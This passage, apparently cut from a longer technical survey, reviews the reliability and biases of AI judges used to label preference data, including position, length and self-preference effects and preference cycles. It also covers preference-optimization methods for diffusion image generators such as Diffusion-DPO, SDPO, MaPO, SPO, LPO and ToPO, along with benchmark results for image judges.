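Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, compared several judges with human verdicts on the PandaLM test set, where each verdict is a win for one answer or a tie. Qwen2.5-72B matched the human verdict on 72.8% of pairs, Qwen3-8B on 70.1%, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 64.8%. Size made a large difference within the PaLM 2 family, but it is a poor guide to accuracy when the models come from different developers. Perfect agreement is not a realistic goal, since people also disagree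 with each other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites agreement rates of 81% and 66% for human raters on two well-known chatbot benchmarks.

The same study measured stability by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict on the question. The average was 2.9% on 14 of the questions, mostly about facts, role-play or extracting information, and 23.6% on the other 15, mostly coding, writing and reasoning. A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 in 86.6% of cases, and reaching 95% took 11 verdicts per question.

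Setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the changes in verdict may come from position bias, because the order of the answers changed at random between trials. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions.

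Scores also varied when a judge rated the same answer repeatedly on a ten-point scale. The standard deviation was about 0.6 points, so the gap between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.36 points or less for both judges, so a target margin based on one pair of single scores would be mostly noise. However, the answers were deliberately well matched, with averages above 9 out of 10, and judges should be more consistent on pairs with a clear winner.

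### Position, length and style

GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions, which would rarely happen by chance. GPT-4.1-mini's favoured it on 17, which could easily happen by chance. Position may not fully explain GPT-4o-mini's result, though. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and the paper acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own writing. Running each comparison in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did when labelling, cancels much of a position effect but doesn't remove a preference for certain writing.

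Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found much smaller position and length effects with a newer judge, GPT-5.2. They trained several versions of a Llama model on the preferences of different groups of people, then had GPT-5.2 rank five models' answers to 3,000 questions, five times per question. Each position took first place between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. The longer answer won 53.7% of the roughly 149,000 pairwise comparisons derived from the rankings, which corresponds to a reward advantage of only 0.15 under the Bradley-Terry model.

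Several differences between the studies could explain this. GPT-5.2 is a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. It ranked five answers at once at temperature zero, and each question came with a specific principle to judge by, which gives length and polish less influence on the ranking. The answers also all came from versions of one Llama model, so they may have differed less in length and format than answers from unrelated models would. Sana and colleagues shuffled the answers for every ranking, which stops position from favouring a particular model but does not make the judge less sensitive to order. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

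No single position gained much on average, but individual rankings still varied. Two rankings of the same five answers had an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.776, which means that they put about 89% of pairs in the same order. At temperature zero, the main difference between rankings was the order in which the judge saw the answers, so that order probably affected many of the remaining 11%. The 53.7% for length is also hard to interpret because the longer answers may have differed in quality from the shorter ones. If they were better on average, some or all of their advantage was deserved, and if they were worse, the bias is larger than the figure shows.

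A cleaner test would give the judge the same content at different lengths or in different formats. It would also help isolate style bias, for which these studies report no comparable figure. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites 2024 work in which formatting and bullet-point density influenced judges.

### A judge's preference for its own outputs

A judge that ranks its own answers above another model's may be biased, or its answers may be better. Researchers have tried several ways to tell which. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with reference judgements of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how much more often a judge votes for its own wrong answers than for those of a similarly capable model. It counts only this difference as bias, because judges make more mistakes on hard problems whoever wrote the answer. *Quantifying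 and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality and allows for bias in either direction, because a judge may also score its own answers too low.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no correct answer. When the source of each selection was hidden from the judges, they slightly favored other models' selections over their own. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised the selection's score, and labeling it as another model's lowered the score, whether or not the label was true.

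Judges can also recognise their own work without a label. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures self-preference as a ratio, where values above 1 indicate bias. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own. One proposed explanation is that judges favour predictable text, and a model's own text is especially predictable to it. When the paper compared only the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but it was 1.03, almost no bias, on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Both papers' results would make sense if the bias depends on whether the judge takes a text to be its own.

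Developers rarely tell the judge who wrote each answer when it labels preference pairs, so the larger concern is that it recognises its own writing and favours it. This is less of a concern when both answers come from the same generator. In datasets that mix answers from many models, the judge could also favour models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this family-level preference with judges that never see their own outputs, and cites evidence that judges also favour models that function similarly to them. Training on such labels could reinforce the judge's own style, as in self-rewarding models, and the same judge would then grade the change as an improvement.

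### Preference cycles

A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has produced a preference cycle, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. Training on all three verdicts pushes the generator in conflicting directions. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called the Cycle Incidence Rate, which needs no human labels. The judge compares every pair among four answers to a prompt, and the rate is the share of prompts on which its verdicts contain at least one cycle. On RewardBench 2, the rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that tossed a coin for each of the six pairs would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts.

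Fewer cycles do not mean more accurate verdicts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B several different judging prompts, and the more accurate ones produced more cycles:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Cycle Incidence Rate |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% |

Their explanation is that P4 tells the judge to declare a tie whenever it has any doubt. A tie cannot be part of a cycle, so a cautious judge produces fewer cycles without evaluating the answers any better. Accuracy and cycles are also measured on different comparisons. Each prompt in the benchmark has one good answer and three worse ones, and accuracy counts only the three comparisons that involve the good answer. A judge could get all of those right and still produce a cycle among the other three answers.

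Liu, Zhang and colleagues use the cycles to find verdicts that are probably wrong. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), searches for the order that agrees with as many verdicts as possible and deletes the verdicts that contradict it. Suppose a judge compares every pair of five answers, and its verdicts fit the order A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats B. If each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses, B and C tie at 0 and D and E tie at −2. TCR deletes only E's win over B, and the rewards become 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, which restores the full order.

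Finding the best order is computationally hard for large groups, so TCR uses a shortcut that puts unbeaten answers first and answers with no wins last, then repeatedly picks the remaining answer with the most wins minus losses. This can miss the best order. In the example, B and C tie once A has been placed, and picking C next would mean deleting two arrows. A single cycle among three answers doesn't show which verdict is wrong, so larger groups help. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers and independent errors, 85% of the deleted verdicts were wrong, compared with 20% of verdicts overall.

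The cleaned rewards then go into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Qwen3-14B was the generator and Qwen3-32B the judge. These are average scores on Arena-Hard over five runs:

| Reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1 |
| Separate scores from 1 to 10 | 48.4 |
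| Win rate, cycles left in | 51.6 |
| Win rate, a random verdict deleted from each cycle | 51.6 |
| HodgeRank (least-squares ranking) | 52.5 |
| TCR | 52.9 |

TCR scored 1.3 points higher than the plain win rate, with a standard deviation of about 1 point between runs. In a second experiment that appears to repeat this set-up, the scores shifted by about a point, but TCR still led by 51.8 to 50.6. TCR also led with the other three prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and its lead was smallest with P4, which produced the fewest cycles. HodgeRank, an existing method that fits one score per answer to all the verdicts, came within half a point of TCR. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from using all the comparisons together, and less from how TCR removes cycles.

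TCR cannot detect a systematic bias. If the judge always prefers longer answers, its verdicts contain no cycles and TCR keeps them all. If the judge usually prefers longer answers, TCR may delete the few verdicts that favored shorter ones, even when those were right. Some cycles are also reasonable. A judge may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for originality, and deleting one of those verdicts removes real information.

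### Training judges to be consistent

TCR repairs verdicts after the judge has given them, whereas FairJudge, which Yang, Feng and colleagues built from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, is trained to give better ones. Among other things, the training aims to reduce mismatches between scoring and comparing. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 gave two rewrites of a sentence 6 and 8 points when it scored them separately, then called them a tie when it saw them together. This pair would count as a clear win if the margin came from the scores, but as a tie if the label came from the comparison.

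Training has three stages. The model first learns from example judgements that include explicit criteria, reasoning and a verdict. It is then trained with DPO on pairs of judgements, where the preferred one follows the criteria despite changes in answer order, length or formatting, and the rejected one shows a bias. Finally, GRPO rewards comparisons that agree with reference scores for the two answers, and short verdicts that match the full-length judgements.

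FairJudge's agreement with people on the PandaLM test set was 76.8%, up from 69.6% for the starting model and four points above Qwen2.5-72B. On a benchmark built with the same process as its training data, the share of cases in which its scores and comparisons agreed rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so about a third still conflicted.

The evidence that FairJudge is less biased is indirect. Yang, Feng and colleagues report no test of how often its verdict changes when the answers swap places or one becomes longer. Leaving out the DPO stage, which targets these biases, lowered agreement with people by only 1.1 points. The preferred judgements for that stage came from a stronger judge, so FairJudge may have learned any biases that judge has. The experiments did not include training a generator on FairJudge's labels.

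### Benchmark accuracy and training value

Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better generator. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning with PPO, where high accuracy on its benchmark was necessary but not sufficient for good results. Accuracy was a strong guide, however, for best-of-N sampling, in which the generator writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The paper advises developers to train a reward model for their own set-up with the best model's recipe instead of simply using the top-ranked model.

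In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 beat the paper's language-model judges on RewardBench 2, but generators trained on its scores were significantly worse in early experiments. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues used the same reward model to choose DPO pairs for Qwen3-8B, the generator scored 49.2 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the 48.8 it scored with pairs chosen by Qwen3-32B. In their tests of judging prompts, the generator trained with the least accurate prompt, P4, had a slightly higher plain win rate than the one trained with the most accurate, P2 (51.6 against 50.6), though that gap is within the variation between runs.

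Liu and colleagues give a general reason for the mismatch. A benchmark measures a reward model's average error on a fixed set of answers, but training favours the answers that the reward model overrates most, and the benchmark may contain few or none of these.

The form of the judge's output also matters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both the accuracy of judges and their value for training on medical and scientific questions. The judges checked each answer against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. Their accuracy was measured against the majority verdicts of three stronger models. Two small Qwen models were then trained on the judges' scores with GRPO, without preference pairs.

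Ratings produced a better generator than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, which alone could easily be chance. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings produced the better generator in 7 of 8, although they made that judge less accurate in all four settings tested. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score, even if that score is accurate. Ratings were also more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in 7 of 8 settings.

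Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation, rather than after, tended to improve both its accuracy and the generator trained on its feedback. This order produced the best generator in 12 of 16 settings and the highest accuracy in five of eight. The advantage was largest with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, perhaps because a mistaken explanation can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

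## The preference loss for diffusion image generators

Many image generators are diffusion models, which produce an image without computing the probability that the DPO loss requires. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces that probability with the error in predicting noise, which diffusion training already uses.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts by mixing random noise into existing images. The noisy version of an image $x_0$ at noise level $t$ is

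$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ holds one random draw from a standard normal distribution for every number in the image. As $t$ goes from 0 to $T$, $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 and $b_t$ rises from 0 to 1, so $x_T$ is pure noise. The Stable Diffusion models in most of the experiments below work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. The latent is a 64×64 grid for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5) and 128×128 for the larger SDXL.

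A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt $c$, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2$. Suppose one number in the image is 0.8, $a_t$ is 0.6, $b_t$ is 0.8 and the noise is −0.5. The noisy value is then 0.08. If the network predicts −0.45, its squared error is 0.0025, and solving the formula for $x_0$ gives an estimate of 0.73.

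At high noise levels, many different images could have produced the same noisy input, so the network's best estimate is a blurry average of them. The generator therefore works in small steps. It starts with pure noise, uses the network's prediction to move to a slightly less noisy image, and repeats. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones add detail. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), better numerical methods have cut the number of network evaluations from hundreds or thousands to as few as 10 to 20. Many generators also use classifier-free guidance, which *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes as blending predictions made with and without the prompt. Exaggerating the difference between the two predictions makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

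### From image probabilities to noise errors

In the original form of diffusion, each denoising step is random. The network's prediction sets the centre of a Gaussian distribution, from which the next, less noisy image is drawn. The probability of a path from noise to image is the product of the probabilities of its steps. But countless paths end at the same image, and computing the image's probability would require integrating over all of them, which is infeasible. A language model avoids this problem because it builds an answer one token after another, so only one path leads to each answer.

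Diffusion-DPO starts by applying DPO to paths instead of finished images. The log-ratio between the generator and the reference model for a path is the sum of the log-ratios for its $T$ steps, or $T$ times their average. A preference dataset contains only the finished images, so Diffusion-DPO recreates the intermediate ones by adding noise to them, as in ordinary training. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that a similar method, D3PO, takes the intermediate images from the generator's own denoising process.

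The average over steps is still inside the log-sigmoid, so each update would need every step of both paths. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that Diffusion-DPO avoids this with Jensen's inequality. Because $-\log\sigma$ curves upwards, the loss at an average reward difference is never higher than the average of the losses. Moving the average outside therefore gives an upper bound, which training can estimate from one random noise level at a time. Suppose a pair's reward difference is 0 at one noise level and 2.4 at another. The loss at the average of 1.2 is 0.26, while the average of the two losses is 0.39. Minimising the bound puts most of the gradient on the first noise level, where the generator does not yet separate the two images.

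The last step turns each log-ratio into noise errors. The log-probability of a Gaussian draw is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from the centre. Here that distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise, and the constants cancel between the two models. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, write the result as a score for each image,

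$$s(x)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c)\|^2$$

which is negative when the generator predicts the noise better than the reference model does. The loss for a pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[s(x^w)-s(x^l)\big]\Big)$$

where $x^w$ is the preferred image and $x^l$ the rejected one. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the coefficient as $\beta T\omega(\lambda_t)$, which keeps the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The shorter form treats both as part of $\beta$. Each term has a counterpart in the language loss:

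| DPO for language models | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | Minus the squared noise error at one random noise level |
| Log-ratio to the reference model | $-s(x)$, the fall in error relative to the reference model |
| Reward difference | $\beta\,[s(x^l)-s(x^w)]$ |
| Four log-probabilities per pair | Four noise predictions per pair |

Unlike a language model's log-probabilities, the scores are random estimates that change with the noise level and the noise itself.

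### When both images get worse

Implementations often average the error over all the numbers in the latent, which makes the changes in error tiny, so $\beta$ has to be large. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses $\beta = 2000$ and reports a gap of about 0.0004 between the two images at the end of training. If, with the same $\beta$, the preferred image's error falls by 0.0002 and the rejected image's rises by 0.0001, the reward difference is $2000\times0.0003=0.6$ and the loss is about 0.44.

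Suppose both errors rise, by 0.0003 for the preferred image and 0.0006 for the rejected one. The gap is again 0.0003 and the loss is still 0.44, although the generator now models the preferred image worse than before training. This is the image version of the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in language models.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found this pattern when they trained SD 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. Both errors tended to rise while the gap between them widened, and with long training the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artifacts. To see why, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors. If training multiplies the rejected image's gradient by $\lambda$ (1 in plain DPO), a small step of size $\eta$ changes the preferred image's error by about

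$$-\eta\left(\|g_w\|^2-\lambda\, g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

If the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected image's is larger, the second term outweighs the first and the preferred image's error rises. For a generator with a single parameter, gradients of 1 and 2, and a step size of 0.0003, the errors rise by 0.0003 and 0.0006, as in the example above. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) gives the same explanation for video generators and finds that the problem arises when the two outputs are similar. *PrefPI* (2026) uses a simple remedy, which is to cap the rejected output's contribution to the loss.

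Fu and colleagues instead adjust $\lambda$ at each step:

$$\lambda=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

The slack $\mu$, between 0 and 1, adds caution. $\lambda$ never exceeds 1, and it stays at 1 if the gradients are unrelated or opposed. Computing exact gradients for every parameter would lengthen a training step from 183 to 314 seconds, so the method, SDPO, uses gradients with respect to the predicted noise, and a step takes 184 seconds.

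The safeguard keeps the preferred image's error from rising, but the reward difference can still decrease. In the one-parameter example, a $\mu$ of 0.6 gives a $\lambda$ of 0.2, and the error falls by 0.00018 for the preferred image and 0.00036 for the rejected one. The reward difference decreases because the rejected image improves more. Real gradients only partly align, and in Fu and colleagues' experiments the reward difference still grew while both errors fell.

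SDPO therefore has something in common with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images, especially on SD 1.5, where $\mu$ was 0.9. Fu and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, and graded the results with HPS v2 and ImageReward, two scoring models trained on human choices:

| Training | SD 1.5, HPS v2 | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, HPS v2 | SDXL, ImageReward |
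|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | −0.05 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 0.284 | 0.66 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 0.283 | 0.62 | 0.294 | 1.03 |

On SD 1.5, SDPO does much better than plain Diffusion-DPO, winning 67.9% of comparisons averaged over five automatic scores, but simple fine-tuning on the preferred images does equally well. On SDXL, fine-tuning makes the generator worse, probably because many of the preferred images are no better than what SDXL already generates. Contrasting them with rejected images, as Diffusion-DPO does, is more useful, and SDPO adds little to that. SDPO helps more on Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that also edits images. Diffusion-DPO raises its HPS v2 score from 0.299 to 0.300, while SDPO raises it to 0.308.

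### Dropping the reference model

Like DPO for language models, Diffusion-DPO can reach a low loss while the generator is still more likely to produce the rejected image than the preferred one. In *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) used SDXL to generate each preferred image from a prompt beginning "Disney style animated image" and each rejected one from the same prompt beginning "Realistic 8k image", so no judge had to choose between them. Diffusion-DPO failed to teach SDXL the cartoon style, which was far from what the reference model usually generates.

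Their alternative, MaPO, uses no reference model. In a revised version of the paper, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) give the loss as

$$L=\ell_w-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\phi(\ell_w)-\phi(\ell_l)\big),\qquad \phi(\ell)=\left(\frac{\ell}{e^{\ell}-1}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the generator's noise errors on the two images. The first term is ordinary diffusion training on the preferred image, which directly discourages a rise in its error. The function $\phi$ turns an error into a score that falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows. With $\beta=1$, errors of 0.1 and 1 become scores of 0.95 and 0.58. Since the score flattens out near zero, the loss gains less and less from making the rejected image worse. The "margin" in the method's name is the gap between these scores, and MaPO subtracts no target margin from it.

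MaPO doesn't run a second network, so training SDXL with it took 14.5% less time and 17.5% less memory than with Diffusion-DPO. On general preferences, MaPO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics (6.34 against 6.03) and about the same on HPS v2.1 and PickScore, another scoring model. Its advantage was larger on tasks whose images differed more from the reference model's, such as cartoons. But in the cartoon, safety and cultural tasks, the vision-language models that graded the results had also filtered the training pairs.

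*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, by Kang, Lim and colleagues, keeps the reference model but updates it during training instead of leaving it frozen. It also adjusts the training for different noise levels.

### Labels at each denoising step

Diffusion-DPO applies the label for a finished image to every noise level, but an image can be preferred overall and still be worse in some respects. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, give the example of two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred one has the better layout, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. Training on this pair favours the flawed detail along with the good layout.

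SPO labels individual steps. At each step, the generator draws four candidates for the next, slightly less noisy image, all from the same current image. An AI judge picks the best and the worst as the preference pair, and the next step starts from one of the four, chosen at random. The candidates share a layout, so the label mostly reflects differences in detail. Because the generator draws them from a known Gaussian distribution, the DPO loss can use their step probabilities directly, without the artificially noised images that Diffusion-DPO has to substitute.

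The judge is a version of PickScore that Liang and colleagues retrained on noisy images, but it did not work well on very noisy ones. Including the noisiest quarter of the steps lowered SD 1.5's PickScore from 21.4 to 19.8, so SPO skips them. Continuing from a randomly chosen candidate also mattered, since always choosing the best or always the worst gave scores below 19.4. On SDXL, one step changes the image too little for a clear comparison, so the judge compares candidates after four steps.

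Ten people compared SPO with Diffusion-DPO on 300 prompts. They preferred SPO's images 58% of the time for visual appeal and 53% overall. On GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects, colours, counts and positions, SPO raised SDXL's score from 53.4 to 55.2, while Diffusion-DPO reached 59.6. SPO's smaller gain is expected because it compares images with the same layout, and these pairs contain little information about what should be in the picture.

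*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes SPO's trouble with noisy images to its judge. PickScore takes pixels as input, so SPO must first estimate the clean image and decode it, and at high noise the estimate is blurry. The paper's method, LPO, builds the judge from a diffusion model, which already takes noisy latents as input. LPO trains the judge with the Bradley-Terry loss on noised images from Pick-a-Pic, then trains the generator only on pairs of candidates whose scores are far enough apart.

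Even a judge that can evaluate noisy images needs training labels that remain valid after noise is added. If an image was preferred for its fine details, noise destroys those details and the label no longer holds. Nearly half of Pick-a-Pic's preferred images had lower aesthetic scores than the rejected images, and about 40% matched the prompt less well by automatic measures. LPO therefore trains its judge only on pairs where the preferred image matches the prompt at least as well and is not much worse aesthetically, which left 168,539 of 511,840 pairs.

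The paper compared several methods on SDXL:

| Method | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.65 | 5.92 | 49.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.22 | 5.94 | 57.8 |
| MaPO | 21.89 | 6.10 | 51.6 |
| SPO | 22.70 | 6.34 | 50.5 |
| LPO | 22.86 | 6.36 | 59.3 |

LPO combines SPO's gains in appearance with Diffusion-DPO's gains in following the prompt. MaPO does worse here than in its own paper, where its PickScore equalled Diffusion-DPO's. The two papers may have tested different versions of MaPO, since the form of its loss changed between 2024 and 2026.

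LPO gains the most from the high-noise steps, which SPO has to skip. Training SD 1.5 only on the noisiest steps raised its PickScore from 20.56 to 21.54, close to the 21.69 from training on all steps. Training only on the least noisy steps lowered it slightly, to 20.46. The early, high-noise steps determine the layout, so a judge that can assess them has more influence over the image.

LPO also needs less compute than SPO or Diffusion-DPO. On SD 1.5 it took 23 GPU-hours, including the judge's training, compared with 80 for SPO and 240 for Diffusion-DPO. The judge can be built from a different model than the generator, but the two must share the encoder that compresses images. A judge built from SD 1.5 raised the GenEval score of SD 2.1, which has the same encoder, from 48.6 to 56.0, but lowered the score of SDXL, which has a different one, from 49.4 to 40.9.

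SPO also needs randomness at each denoising step. Liang and colleagues note that it therefore does not apply to flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, which follow a deterministic path from noise to image. LPO's experiments did not cover these models. Diffusion-DPO does not have this restriction, because the error in a flow model's predicted direction can replace the noise error in its loss.

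### Labels for regions and words

A preference may also depend on one part of the image. Xu and colleagues use the prompt "a robot with black visor and number 42 on its chest". One image may win because its number is legible, yet Diffusion-DPO applies the label equally to the robot, the background and the lighting.

The ToPO method locates the relevant differences without further labels. It adds the same noise to both images and measures the reference model's error at each position. The loss gives more weight to positions and noise levels where the two errors differ more. Since two images for one prompt differ almost everywhere, ToPO then uses cross-attention, the part of the network that links words to image regions, to favour differences connected to words in the prompt. The preference label still determines the direction of training.

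Sixteen people compared SDXL images from ToPO and Diffusion-DPO without knowing which was which. With ties allowed, they preferred ToPO's images overall in 63.3% of comparisons and for faithfulness to the prompt in 65.3%. On SD 1.5, Xu and colleagues tested whether the placement of the weights mattered. PickScore was 21.54 with ToPO's weights, 21.38 with the same weights shuffled among positions, and 21.24 with equal weights. Correct placement helped, but the shuffled weights still produced about half of the gain over equal weights, which is hard to explain if ToPO works by finding the right regions. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the pattern may be chance.

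In *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) control how the two images in each pair differ when they create the pair. Their pipeline generates an image, uses a detector and a vision-language model to describe its objects, and uses an editing model to change one property, such as the colour of a ball. This produces two nearly identical images, each with its own caption. Other AI models check the results, but they don't need to rank the images, because each caption fits only one of them. The dataset contains 57,474 original images and 94,502 edited ones.

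The loss, BiDPO, compares captions instead of images. For an image of a red ball and a blue cube, it rewards the generator for predicting the noise better with the correct caption than with "a blue ball and a red cube". The image is the same in both cases, so differences in lighting or background cannot affect the comparison. The loss makes the same comparison for the edited image with the captions' roles reversed, and a mask reduces the weight of everything outside the edited objects. Liu, Peng and colleagues tested BiDPO on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts with several objects and properties. They report an average improvement over the base model of 17% in matching colours, shapes and textures to the right objects, and 10% overall.

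## AI judges of images and the generators trained on their labels

Most of the diffusion experiments above used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between images. Developers can replace human labelers with two kinds of AI judge. A scoring model, such as PickScore or HPS, takes an image and its prompt and outputs a score, and the image with the higher score is labeled as preferred. A vision-language model (VLM), such as GPT-4o, follows written instructions to score each image or compare two.

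AI labels from most scoring models reflect the taste of the people whose choices trained them. These models typically start from a network such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and then train on human choices. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) reports that the dataset behind PickScore holds 851,000 choices by web users, and the one behind HPS v2 holds 798,000 by experts. VQAScore is an exception, because it uses the probability a VLM gives that the image fits the prompt.

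A prompted VLM needs no preference dataset of its own, and developers can change its criteria by rewriting the instructions, but it costs more than scoring models do. Karthik and colleagues estimate that five scoring models can label 232,000 images for less than $20, while GPT-4o would cost over $450 for the image input alone.

### The first comparisons of image judges

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tests both kinds of judge on four criteria. In the alignment pairs, one image matches the prompt better, for example in its objects, colours or counts. In the safety pairs, one image is violent, disturbing or sexual and the other is a milder version. In the quality pairs, the worse image is blurred or has a distorted face, limb or object. In the bias test, the judge sees images of people of different ages, races and genders and rates how likely each person is to have a given occupation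 or education. No image is better than another, so two ratings count as correct if they are close together.

These are accuracies for seven of the judges, leaving out ties on the first three criteria:

| Judge | Alignment | Safety | Quality | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 (scoring model) | 70.1% | 41.3% | 93.5% | 55.0% |
| PickScore (scoring model) | 64.6% | 42.2% | 89.6% | 31.0% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 (open VLM) | 67.6% | 60.0% | 65.1% | 25.4% |
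| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 100.0% | 98.7% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4V | 67.0% | 97.6% | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 55.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.9% | 78.9% | 70.4% | 57.7% |

The scoring models did about as well as the best VLMs on alignment and came close on quality, but on safety they chose the harmful image more often than the harmless one, probably because they had learned what people find attractive and little about harm. Leaving out ties makes a judge that often declares them look more accurate. GPT-4o never chose the harmful image, but it called about 65% of the safety pairs a tie. With ties counted as errors, its accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below PickScore's 37.2%.

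Some of the VLMs were very sensitive to the order of the images. InternVL-Chat 1.5 judged alignment correctly on 75.8% of pairs when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat had the opposite bias, with accuracies of 31.1% and 73.0%. Across six rating scales, InternVL's alignment accuracy ranged from 18.9% to 75.8%, while GPT-4o's stayed between 56.3% and 63.9%. A target margin based on InternVL's scores would therefore depend heavily on the prompt's format.

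Chen, Du and colleagues also tested the labels in training. They used DPO to train six copies of SD 1.5, each on a different judge's labels. People then ranked the six copies' images from 1 (best) to 6, using 100 prompts for each criterion:

| Judge that supplied the labels | Alignment, average rank | Safety, average rank | Bias, average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
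| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4V | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

Labels from HPS v2.1, a much smaller model than the VLMs, produced the best generator for alignment, and labels from Gemini Ultra produced the best for safety. The alignment result is fragile. Ranks would average 3.5 if people had never tied any of the six images in a set, so the lower averages here imply many ties. HPS's lead also depended on the random noise the images started from. When all six copies of the generator started from the same noise, Gemini Ultra (average rank 2.15, where lower is better) and GPT-4o (2.16) were slightly ahead of HPS (2.21). With different noise, HPS (2.42) was ahead of GPT-4o (2.66).

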